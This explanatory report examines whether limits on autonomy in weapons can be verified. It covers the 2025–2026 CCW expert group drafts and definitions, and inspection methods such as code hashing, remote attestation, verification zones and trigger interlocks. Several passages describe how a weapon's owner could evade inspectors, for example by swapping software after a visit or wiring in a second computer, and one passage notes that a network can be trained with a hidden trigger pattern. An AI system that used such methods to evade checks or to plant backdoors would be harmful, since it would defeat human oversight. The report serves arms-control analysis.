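# Verifying compliance with limits on autonomy in weapons systems

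## What limits on autonomy are proposed, and what would it mean to verify them?

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator. An engagement here is a single use of force against one target or one specific group of targets. Navies have for decades had guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Drones and image recognition have since made it feasible to build mobile autonomous weapons that search for and attack vehicles or people, and governments have been discussing since 2014 whether to restrict them. Any restriction raises the question of how one government could tell whether another is complying. With most weapons there is something to count or measure, but software alone may determine whether a drone is flown by remote control or attacks on its own, and this can change from one day to the next.

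The discussions take place in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the CCW as a framework with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2017, a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) replaced informal meetings on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The GGE drafts and recommends but cannot make law.

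### Three drones and a definition

Three weapons that look much alike from the outside can fall on different sides of the definition.

A remotely operated weapon has nobody on board, and a person at a distance orders its attacks. With a piloted drone, for example, an operator watches the video feed, steers, and orders each strike. Artificial intelligence may help the operator while the decision to attack stays with a person. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a vision system that draws attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them itself.

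The operator of a homing drone picks out a particular truck on the screen and orders the attack. The drone then tracks and hits that truck by itself, even if the radio link fails in the last seconds. Because a person chose the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the definition above.

A searching munition differs in that no person chooses the specific target. A commander gives it an area and a description of what to look for, such as a type of air-defence radar, and it circles until its sensors find a match and then attacks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, explicitly counts a system as a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) even when an operator has set the parameters of its targets, as the commander does here.

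A human is "in the loop" if a person must order each engagement, as with the piloted drone and the homing drone, and "on the loop" if the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. A searching munition has a human on the loop while its link works and its supervisor is alert, but if the link fails, nobody can stop it. Both terms describe how people are using a weapon at a given time, and one weapon may allow several modes.

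Older autonomous weapons have caused less concern than munitions that search for their targets. The Dutch peace organisation PAX observed in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that established defensive systems stand near their users and react to simple target profiles, namely projectiles in the sky. The operator can see the surroundings, has a fair idea of what might set the weapon off, and can switch it off. Mobility, swarming and more complex target recognition erode those conditions.

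The GGE has revised its definition several times. In November 2024 it provisionally covered systems that "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it. The December 2025 draft required all three functions, as does the final version of September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) sets out and criticises the final version, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together" if the combination is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal result and without intervention by a human operator. The change from "and/or" to "and" may matter in borderline cases. If a person marks a convoy and the drone decides which truck to hit, the drone's owner could argue that it falls outside the definition because a person did the identifying. Sari (2026), in a working paper on what it means to select a target, quotes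 a simpler definition that omits identification and requires only that a weapon select and engage targets without human intervention.

Aurel Sari, the international lawyer who wrote both pieces, is more troubled by the word "capable". Modern forces link sensors, analysis software and launchers into networks in which any sensor may feed any weapon. He argues that, read literally, the definition could include a component merely because it might contribute to an autonomous attack, and which combination counts as the weapon may change from hour to hour. According to a *Washington Post* investigation described in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), the US military used a chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. The chatbot does not fire anything itself, so whether it is part of an autonomous weapon would depend on what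 else it is connected to and whether a person stands in between. A definition based on capability is also hard to check from outside, because software can add or remove the capability.

### Five kinds of limit

The most sweeping proposal is a ban on possessing the capability at all, whatever use the owner intends. A moratorium would stop development or deployment only for a time. Human Rights Watch (2021) recorded that an informal group of ten, among them Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, wanted a new CCW protocol to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft was much narrower. It covered only autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law, which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and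 take precautions. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed the paragraph on 3 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

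A rule that a person must order each attack would restrict how weapons are used, but not the hardware itself. A state could own munitions that search for targets but would have to operate them with a human in the loop. The usual objection is that some threats arrive too quickly for this. In another United Nations transcript, from earlier that week, Singapore's delegate objected to a phrase that would have had people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. He said that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument for exempting missile defence, but a weaker one against a rule for munitions that circle for an hour looking for trucks.

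Other proposals limit what a weapon may target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a clause that would forbid developing or using systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to obtain such weapons once armies have them. The ICRC proposed adding the ban because the July 2026 draft report did not contain one.

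Some proposed limits would permit autonomous attacks but restrict their targets, area and duration. Under the December 2025 draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration and geographical scope of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. The ICRC would go further on targets and allow only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, because other objects can change status. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target then but protected by the afternoon, and a munition still searching for it would not detect the change. The draft gives no figures for its limits. The ICRC told the GGE that the text fixed no maximum area or duration, and by then the chair's proposal no longer mentioned the number of engagements.

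The remaining approach is a general standard of human control, meaning the degree of human judgement over an attack that a rule requires. Campaigners and the ICRC use the phrase "meaningful human control". The GGE worked for years with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes several states pressing in March 2026 for binding language to that effect. In the last week of talks the chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead. Israel's delegate welcomed the change because people could easily read the old phrase as meaning ongoing human control over a running system. In Israel's view, human judgement can enter through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Canada held that control may be direct or indirect and may come before or during an attack. Bangladesh worried that "indirectly" would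 let human involvement become remote or procedural. The ICRC held that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in each particular attack.

So if a commander carefully planned an attack and launched a munition that searches for targets with nobody watching it, that might satisfy Canada's or Israel's version of the standard but would plainly break a duty to order each attack.

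### What "verification" means

Verification has three meanings in this field. Engineers use the word for checking that a system meets its specification, and much of the testing that the GGE discussed is of that kind. Soldiers use it for the duty of those who plan an attack, under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to do everything feasible to confirm that the target is not civilian. This report uses the word as it is used in arms control, for the process by which parties to an agreement establish whether the others are keeping it.

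Passing engineering verification, complying with a treaty, and being able to prove compliance to another government are separate matters. A munition that finds and destroys enemy radars without error has passed its engineering verification, but if a treaty requires a person to order each attack, the munition breaches it every time it fires without an order. A badly built piloted drone might fail its engineering tests and still comply with the treaty. An operator can also confirm a target carefully but leave no evidence that would persuade another government that a person was involved.

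Treaty verification can be effective even if it misses violations too small to change the military balance. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, gave the classic standard in 1988, when the US Senate was considering the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He considered verification effective if, when one party exceeds the limits in any militarily significant way, the others will detect it early enough to respond and deny that party the benefit of the violation.

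Nitze had missiles in mind, and his standard fits some of the five limits better than others. An army that secretly prepares 50,000 drones to select their own targets has done something militarily significant, and its neighbours would want to know before a war. One munition that kills one surrendering soldier does not change the balance of power, but a ban on targeting people is meant to prevent such deaths. A verification regime could therefore meet Nitze's standard and still miss most of the violations that the humanitarian limits are meant to prevent.

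The limits also differ in what a checker would have to establish.

| Limit | What would break it | Where the evidence would lie |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the capability | Owning a weapon that can choose its own targets | In the weapon and its software, at any time |
| Duty that a person order each attack | One engagement that nobody ordered | In what passed between operator and weapon at that moment |
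| Ban on targeting people | A target profile that represents people, or an attack that such a profile set off | In the software, and in what the weapon struck |
| Bounds on area, duration and target type | A mission outside the permitted bounds | In the mission settings and the weapon's actual path and targets |
| General standard of human control | Too little human judgement for the circumstances | Spread across design, training, planning and orders |

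The general standard has an extra difficulty because two governments could agree on every fact about an attack and still disagree about whether it was a violation. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate accepted the need for human control but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves. That position makes the problem worse, because if each state sets its own test, an outside checker has no common test to apply.

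### Where the talks stand

The December 2025 draft left all checking to the state that owns the weapon. Before deployment, governments should conduct legal reviews to determine whether they could lawfully use a new weapon. They should also test and evaluate their systems, including in realistic simulations. They must have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that might have broken the law. States could choose to share their legal review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The draft did not provide for international inspections, declarations of stocks or a right to demand evidence from another party.

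The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Judging by In den Bosch's presentation of it a week later, nothing had changed on this point. He listed a definition, the application of humanitarian law with related prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, and measures on responsibility and accountability. He mentioned no inspectors and no international body to hold data or investigate. The drafting had been moving away from such measures. On 3 September he told delegations that he had cut back one of the closing paragraphs, in the part of the text where the December draft dealt with suppressing and investigating violations, so that it no longer interfered in "internal matters".

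Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Russia, the United States and others later also insisted on removing references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Two of these bear directly on verification. A checker could examine a weapon during design and development, before anyone has used it, and traceability would let an investigator reconstruct how a weapon came to fire. According to a *Washington Post* story that Yu relays, American and Russian diplomats, with about ten legal experts each, rewrote the text in a closed room over the last 15 hours, and negotiators deleted a requirement for human review before an attack on a target that AI had selected. The story rests on anonymous sources, but Austria's delegate said openly at the September preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the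 last minute.

The text that survived still contains more than the GGE had agreed before. According to Human Rights Watch, the report includes the definition, a statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the agreement a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical division.

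The parties then had to decide what to do with it at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower plan of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The conference adopted neither plan in full. According to the legal news service Jurist, it ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers the technology. The parties instead gave the GGE until 2028 to draft an instrument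 and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. That choice matters a great deal for verification, because a state that has made only a political commitment has no legal duty to let anyone check it.

Support for binding rules has grown quickly, although the published counts do not all measure the same thing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft in September 2025, and over 70 a year later. Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters of negotiations in that same later month, 70 of them parties to the CCW and so a majority of its members. During the Review Conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though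 Jurist describes those 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Under the consensus rule, no majority could have carried the decision.

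## Can an inspector tell whether a weapon is able to attack on its own?

Suppose an inspector from another country or an international treaty organisation visits an air base in peacetime and may examine the drones there. What she could find out depends on which limit she is checking. The table covers the five limits described above and a sixth, a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew, because that would be the easiest to inspect.

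| Limit | What an inspector could observe | What she could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles | Weapon bays, mounts, guns and warheads | Mounts in storage elsewhere, ready to fit |
| Ban on the autonomous capability | Cameras, processors and radio links, and the code if the owner opens it | What software the owner will load next week |
| Duty that a person order each attack | A control station, a working link, perhaps a lock on the firing circuit | Whether a person will order any given attack |
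| Ban on targeting people | Types of sensor, size of warhead | Which objects the software treats as targets |
| Bounds on area, duration and target type | Battery or fuel capacity, and so the longest possible flight | The bounds that a commander will set for a mission |
| General standard of human control | Consoles, manuals, training, numbers of operators | How much judgement those operators will exercise |

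### Limits that show on the outside

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles the best option for both verification and international security. He is a physicist who has worked on the technical problems of disarmament since 1985. To carry weapons, an aircraft needs a bomb bay, a gun, or hard points, the reinforced places under the wings or fuselage where missiles hang. Inspectors could confirm that a country's uncrewed aircraft have none of these, and observers could watch for them at military exercises. European states used both methods under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, and the Vienna Document of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe still provides for them. Inspectors could also easily tell which vehicles the ban covers. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) pointed out in *Compliance Measures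 for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that most of them have no room for a crew.

Altmann nonetheless thinks it is too late for such a ban. By 2024 around 40 countries had armed uncrewed aircraft and around 30 were producing or developing their own, and he does not expect them to give these up soon. The heavy use of drones in Ukraine makes that conclusion hard to dispute. The ban would also be easier to check for large aircraft than for small ones. A hard point that can carry a missile is built into the wing, but a soldier can attach a grenade to a small commercial drone with a plastic clip. Finding no clip during an inspection is therefore weak evidence that the drone will not be armed later.

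A less sweeping version would restrict only certain physical features. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, suggest choosing features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance, payload or warhead. States that feared swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all weaponised small drones, whatever their software. In several Cold War treaties, governments' real worry was nuclear warheads, but a rule about warheads alone would have been harder to verify, so they banned or limited whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried them.

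The rule also forbids weapons that nobody objects to. A ban on small armed drones would cover those that a soldier flies by hand. Armies now value these highly, so the ban would probably meet the same resistance as a ban on large armed drones.

Physical features are more useful for verifying limits on area and duration. A munition that flies at 60 kilometres an hour on a 20-minute battery can cover at most 20 kilometres, whatever its software does. An inspector could check this by examining the battery and asking for a demonstration flight. A treaty could cap the endurance of certain munitions, and the cap would hold even if the owner secretly changed the software, but it would not prevent a munition from attacking the wrong target during its flight.

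### Why a ban on the capability is the hardest case

An engineer would not need to add any parts to a homing drone to make it search for its own targets. The drone already has a camera, which its operator needs to find a target such as a truck. It also has image-recognition software and a processor fast enough to run it, because it must follow the truck after the radio link fails. Its computer can already steer it into the target and set off the warhead.

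Making the drone attack on its own means changing the step at which it waits for a person. Its program might, for example, rank the vehicles in view, display them, and wait until the operator confirms one. A modified version could wait five seconds and then confirm the top-ranked vehicle by itself. This would change only a few lines in a very large program. The manufacturer might even have included this behaviour as a setting, for use on test ranges or for customers with different rules. Gubrud and Altmann wrote in 2013 that making a weapon fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch" if it already finds, tracks and prioritises targets but still needs a "go" signal from a person.

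Inspectors cannot tell the position of that switch by looking at the hardware. Scharre and Lamberth note that a "smart" missile may look the same as a "dumb" one, and that an observer may be able to see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes that inspectors first look for specialised AI chips. AI software runs much faster on these chips, and he expects that an army buying a multimillion-dollar autonomous vehicle would want them. He concedes that ordinary processors can also run AI and may be enough for a small drone. A more serious problem is that permitted weapons now need the same chips. A homing drone uses one to follow its target, and a piloted drone may use one to highlight objects for its operator. Finding such a chip would therefore prove almost nothing, though finding none in a large vehicle might be mildly reassuring.

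The remaining option is to inspect the code, which owners have good reasons to keep secret. Someone who has read a drone's recognition software could work out which decoys would fool it or how to break its communications link, although an enemy that captures an intact drone may learn some of this anyway. Altmann thinks armed forces would find such an inspection much too intrusive. Scharre and Lamberth are a little more hopeful. They point out that states have accepted intrusive inspections before, and that new techniques may one day let inspectors verify how a program behaves without seeing its private contents.

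Even if the owner opened the code and the inspector found that every attack required an order from a person, the owner could load a different version as soon as the inspector left. Altmann, and Scharre and Lamberth, treat this objection as the most damaging. Building missiles in violation of a treaty takes factories and time, and satellites may notice, but a state can break a limit on autonomy by copying a file to thousands of drones. It could keep the file on a server for years and distribute it the night before a war.

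Verification would then fail to meet Nitze's standard of timely detection, because a weapon's owner might commit the violation only hours before benefiting from it. Altmann concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon could not attack autonomously. He also quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which judged arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for technical means of verifying it.

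Gubrud and Altmann saw the need for testing as one obstacle to cheating. Militarily powerful autonomous weapons would probably need extensive testing in autonomous operation, and large trials are difficult to hide. An army that relied on an untested secret mode would be taking a considerable risk. I would be less confident today that testing is an obstacle.

Lawful trials of the homing mode use nearly all the parts that an autonomous attack would, and engineers can train and test recognition software on video from every piloted mission without any further flights.

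### "What a system is capable of doing"

Under the GGE's final report, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it is capable of doing. On 4 September 2026, a few hours before the group adopted the report, the chair put on record how he understood the words "is capable of". According to the United Nations transcript, he said that they apply to everything that follows in the definition, and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", not the purpose its engineers designed it for or its primary function. Delegations had proposed both of those tests, but the group had not adopted them.

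The chair's reading helps an inspector because she would only have to show that an autonomous mode exists. In the United Nations transcript of 31 August, Ireland's delegate opposed adding "designed to" to the definition because it would create a loophole. With that wording, an owner whose drone turned out to have an autonomous mode could say that the mode was for testing, or that the drone was really a reconnaissance aircraft, and the inspector would then have to prove what the designers intended.

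But she would need access to the software to show that. Shortly after the chair spoke, Turkey's delegate listed the understandings on which Turkey would join the consensus. One was that the report does not require states to share proprietary technologies, "source code or training data sets". Another was that nothing in it should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities. Turkey, which exports armed drones to many countries, also said the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

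Together, the two statements define an autonomous weapon by a property of its software and deny outsiders any right to see that software. An outside inspector could only accept the owner's word or infer capability from the hardware, which would cast suspicion on most modern drones with a camera and a decent processor, including many that will never choose a target. Turkey's statement binds nobody else and did not weaken the report, which does not provide for inspections anyway. But it suggests that at least one important producer would resist inspections if the GGE tried to add them.

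Some of these statements are better supported than others. The words "capable of" are reliable because EJIL: Talk! quotes them from the adopted report. The chair's explanation and Turkey's reservation rest on a transcript produced by speech-recognition software, and the United Nations warns that such transcripts are not official records. Turkey asked for its statement to appear in writing on the convention's website, and the chair agreed, but UNODA's (2026) document list for the session shows only a working paper from Turkey.

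The chair's explanation also leaves unclear whether "capable" means capable with the software now on board or capable after an update, which matters a great deal for verification. If only the current software counts, a drone could become an autonomous weapon or stop being one from one day to the next. If possible updates count too, the definition would cover almost any homing drone, since a few lines of code would convert it.

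The same paragraph creates another difficulty by excluding weapons that engage a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system decides which objects to attack, the exclusion does not apply. The same munition could therefore be excluded or not, depending on whether its crew sets it to attack the four tanks at a certain crossroads or any tanks in the valley. An inspector examining the munition in a hangar cannot know which instruction the crew will give.

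The chair called the definition a working one, and the GGE has until 2028 to develop it. Inspectors still seem unlikely to get a right to read source code. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at the Review Conference in November, Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report.

### What reading the code could establish

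Even with full access, an inspector could not simply run the code through a tool that determines whether the drone will ever fire without an order. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that rules out such a tool for programs in general. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

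A perfect checker cannot exist, because it could be used to determine whether any program ever stops. Let P be any program, such as one that searches for a number with some rare property and stops if it finds one. Drone software could be written to run P and fire as soon as P stops, so checking whether the drone can fire would also reveal whether P ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. These results apply to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A checker could in principle go through every state that a real computer might enter, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

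Rice's theorem is a limited obstacle to arms control because an inspector needs an answer about one program, not a method that works on all programs. A treaty could require the owner to write that program so that the answer is easy to find. The inspector could also use a checker that sometimes fails to reach a verdict, provided that the treaty counts an inconclusive result as a failure and requires the owner to simplify the code.

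For a weapon, this might mean that only one short routine can send the signal to fire, and only after receiving a valid order from the operator's console. Engineers have proved properties of much longer programs. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code did what their specification required. seL4 is designed partly to keep programs on the same computer from interfering with each other, and a weapon would need the same separation to keep its recognition software from sending the signal to fire. The proof took years and assumed that the hardware behaved correctly.

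Mittelsteadt builds an inspection scheme on the same idea. It divides a weapon into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed and which everyone assumes contain AI. He argues that experts have been wrong to think an inspector must examine the whole weapon to rule out hidden AI. On a drone, the subsystem that releases the weapons would be open, while fuel management, navigation and the operating system could stay closed. The inspector would trace where the weapons subsystem gets its instructions. The drone fails if any can come from a closed zone, and passes if they all come from an open zone and lead back to a person.

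Engineers could separate the zones by leaving out any physical connection between them or by installing a checkpoint, a small program that blocks unauthorised instructions. For example, a checkpoint might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but not the command to fire.

This is the most promising form of code inspection, because owners would reveal only a simple part of the weapon and keep their technical advantage in the rest. Mittelsteadt admits that existing weapons are too interconnected for this without substantial redesign, that the checkpoint might slow them down, and that openness could make them easier to hack.

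His example of the coordinates also shows how little the scheme might guarantee. If software in a closed zone chooses the target and a person only presses a button, the checkpoint will work perfectly even though the person contributes almost nothing. Gubrud and Altmann would not accept that, because their proposal requires the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment.

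### Why a neural network resists reading

The recognition software in a modern drone is usually a neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations governed by numbers called weights. A training program runs the network on many labelled images and adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network's output matches the labels. An inspector can read every weight and still not know what the network recognises, because what it has learned about trucks or people, for example, is spread across all the weights. Mittelsteadt remarks that even the most talented engineers cannot decipher this kind of software.

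Researchers can identify what some parts of a network respond to, but they cannot list every image in which it would report a target. Mathematical proof can sometimes show that small changes to a particular image will not change the network's output. But to prove that a network never reports a person as a target, someone would first have to define in pixels what a person looks like in every posture, kind of clothing and light. A dishonest trainer can also make a network behave normally except when a certain pattern appears in the image, and an inspector who does not know the pattern is unlikely to find it.

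What the network recognises matters little for a rule that a person must order each attack, as long as the network cannot trigger an attack itself, but it matters a great deal for a ban on targeting people. Requiring inspectors to confirm that a munition's network cannot recognise people could make the weapon more dangerous to civilians. A munition meant for tanks should break off its attack if civilians are standing next to the tank, so it must be able to detect them. The same output, "person at this position", could cancel an attack or trigger one, depending on the ordinary code that uses it, and the difference could again be a single line.

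### Keeping the approved software in place

An inspector who has read the firing routine and is satisfied with it still needs to know that the weapon runs this routine and will keep running it. Computer engineers have developed several techniques for similar problems, mostly to protect companies and their customers from hackers.

Many methods for checking a weapon's code use a hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from a piece of data. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. Mittelsteadt gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words in the King James Version reduce to a string of 64 characters. An inspector could keep the hash of a weapon's code without keeping the code itself, then compute the hash again on her next visit. A mismatch would show that the code had changed.

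Most changes would be innocent. Armies often alter drone software, for example to cope with new kinds of jamming, so if the hash covered the whole program, nearly every visit would produce a mismatch. It makes more sense to hash only the firing routine and the settings that control it, since these rarely need to change. If the hash left out the settings, an owner could turn off the confirmation requirement without altering the hash.

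Reproducible builds help an inspector link the source code that programmers write to the machine code that computers run. A program called a compiler translates source code into machine code, and two translations of the same source may normally differ in trivial ways, such as an embedded date. With a reproducible build, anyone who uses the same source and tools gets exactly the same machine code. The inspector could therefore compile the source herself and compare hashes. A match proves that the machine code came from the source she read, provided that the compiler translated it faithfully, but not that this machine code is on the weapon.

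The technique also requires access to the source code, and it works poorly for neural networks. To reproduce a network's weights, the inspector would need its training data and would have to repeat the whole training process exactly. Turkey's reservation covers both source code and training data.

Measured start-up provides a record of what a particular computer has loaded. When the computer is switched on, each program computes the hash of the next one before handing over control, and sends it to a protected chip. The chip does not simply store the hashes in a list that someone could edit. It combines each one with the value it already holds:

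new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

The final value therefore depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. Malicious software that loads later cannot restore the expected value, because the chip does not let software undo earlier additions until the computer restarts.

Remote attestation lets an inspector check that value from a distance. The inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with its current value, using a secret key that never leaves the chip, and sends back the result. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. If the signature is valid and the value matches the expected one, the inspector knows that a computer containing this chip started up with the approved software.

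Attestation would establish much more than an occasional visit could, but it would not show that the software complies with the treaty. Someone would have to determine that beforehand. It also would not cover mission data that the weapon reads after starting up, or an attack that alters the software while it runs. Finally, it would not show that the computer with the chip is the one that controls the weapon. An owner could leave the approved computer in place to answer inspectors and connect a second one to the motors and the warhead. Someone would have to examine the wiring to rule this out.

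The larger difficulty is that the suspected cheat owns the hardware. Companies usually use attestation to detect intruders on their own machines. But a government that wanted to deceive inspectors could open the chip and try to extract its key, or could have made the chip itself and kept a copy of the key. The parties would need chips that all of them trusted, perhaps from a jointly supervised production line. They would also have to decide what happens in wartime, when responding to attestation requests by radio would reveal a drone's position. If attestation stopped when fighting began, the owner could load new software just when the limits mattered, although the other parties could take the interruption as a warning.

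Mittelsteadt discusses two further ways to avoid some of the secrecy problem. One is to give inspectors a scrambled version of the code that runs normally but is meant to be unreadable. He cites an estimate by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that an expert could undo the best scrambling of the time in about a day.

The other idea is to monitor the faint radio waves that a computer's circuits give off, which vary with the instructions they are carrying out. A sensor on the weapon could learn the normal pattern and report any departure from it. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that a battlefield would be harder than a laboratory, since ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming all affect the signal. The sensor would also detect a forbidden autonomous mode only when the weapon ran it,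 so peacetime monitoring would miss a mode that was kept unused until a war.

### A lock on the trigger

A physical interlock would rely less on software. It is a circuit between the drone's computer and its firing mechanism that cuts off power to the mechanism until a valid coded order arrives from outside the drone. Without that order, the warhead would not go off, whatever program the flight computer was running. The United States has used locks of this general kind, called permissive action links, on nuclear weapons since the 1960s.

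The circuit in such a lock could be simple enough for an inspector to understand completely. She could pick drones at random, trace the wiring, test that the firing mechanism does not work without a code, and seal the casing. This would prove that those drones, as built, could not fire without a message from outside.

The owner could still remove the lock. A government wants the locks on its nuclear weapons to work because they protect it from thieves and rogue officers, but a government that planned to violate a treaty would want to get round the locks on its own drones. Rewiring a drone is slower than copying a file, though. If a technician needed half an hour per drone, converting the 50,000 drones in the earlier example would take 25,000 hours, or about a month for 100 technicians working eight hours a day. Other countries might notice the work or find broken seals in that time. So although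 a lock could not prevent a violation, it would bring verification closer to meeting Nitze's standard, which requires detecting a violation in time to respond effectively. The owner could shorten the delay by training more technicians or by designing the drones so that the lock came out easily, so inspectors would need to examine the design as well.

A lock also cannot verify that a person sent the order. A computer at the control station could issue valid codes automatically, and the drone would respond in the same way. Inspectors would need records of what happened at the console, such as the "glass boxes" that Gubrud and Altmann propose, to check whether a person gave the order.

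The hardest design question is when the order must arrive. If the lock accepts it at launch, it permits a munition that searches for its own target, because an ordinary order to fire does not specify what to hit. If the lock requires an order in the last second before impact, the enemy can stop the homing drone by jamming its link, even though the operator has properly chosen the truck. The order could include a picture of the truck, but the drone's recognition software would then have to match the picture to the vehicle ahead, and nobody can fully inspect that software.

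One compromise would be an order that expires. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers about 280 metres in ten seconds. If the lock shut again ten seconds after the order, the drone could finish an attack through jamming, but it could not go hunting across a valley. It might still hit the wrong truck within those 280 metres. The lock's timer would at least be a piece of hardware that an inspector could test, and this seems to me the nearest that inspection

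 can come to separating a homing drone from a searching munition.

### Weapons that may lawfully fire by themselves

Most proposals for a ban would leave some autonomous weapons in service. Altmann would exempt close-in defence systems with an automatic mode, such as the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships use against incoming missiles. These missiles can arrive too fast for a person to order each burst, and the crew's lives are at stake.

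The chair's reading of the GGE's definition would not exempt such a gun, because the gun can identify, select and engage targets by itself and its defensive purpose does not count. This has no immediate consequence, because the report defines autonomous weapons without banning them all. But a treaty that used the definition for a general ban would need a separate exception to allow such guns.

Gubrud and Altmann propose strict conditions for an exception. The system must protect a place or vehicle with people in it against projectiles that arrive too fast for a human to respond, and an accountable person must supervise the system. If there is time for a human decision, the system must wait for one until safety compels it to act. It must never engage people autonomously. They believe such exceptions would not be particularly difficult to verify if they were narrow and clearly defined.

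That is plausible for some of the conditions. An inspector can see that a gun is bolted to the deck of a crewed ship, that it has a supervisor's console, and how far it can shoot. A gun fixed to a ship is also poorly suited to searching the countryside. The other conditions depend on software, which controls how long the gun waits for the supervisor and classifies an object as a missile or not by its speed, size and course. Later versions of Phalanx can also engage helicopters and small boats, which carry people. Whether such a gun may fire at a boat without an order depends on its settings, so the inspector faces the same problem as with the software switch.

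The exception also makes inspectors' findings less conclusive. Under a total ban, a working autonomous mode found anywhere would prove a violation. Once some autonomous modes are lawful, the owner may keep the code, the engineers who maintain it and the ranges where they test it. An inspector who found such code would have to show that it was meant for a forbidden weapon, which brings back the question of purpose that the chair's reading had removed.

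Mobile defences would be even harder to fit within the exception. In the same statement of 4 September, Turkey said it did not understand the report to preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised in advance, "including for self-protection and navigation". A drone allowed to fire on its own to protect itself is not tied to a ship or a base, and it has no crew whose lives would justify the exception. Drones that hunt other drones raise a similar problem. They target machines, and their users can reasonably call them defensive, but many could attack ground vehicles after a software change.

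States could keep the exception narrow by listing the permitted systems by type and mounting, rather than defining defence in general. The European agreements on conventional forces offer a model. Under them, governments exchanged photographs of their weapons and, for tanks, the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. Altmann recommends a similar exchange for remotely operated weapons that would also include their size. Inspectors could fairly easily check a list of ship-mounted and base-mounted guns against what they saw. But such a list would exclude interceptor drones, so armies that depend on them against mass drone attacks would have a strong reason to refuse it.

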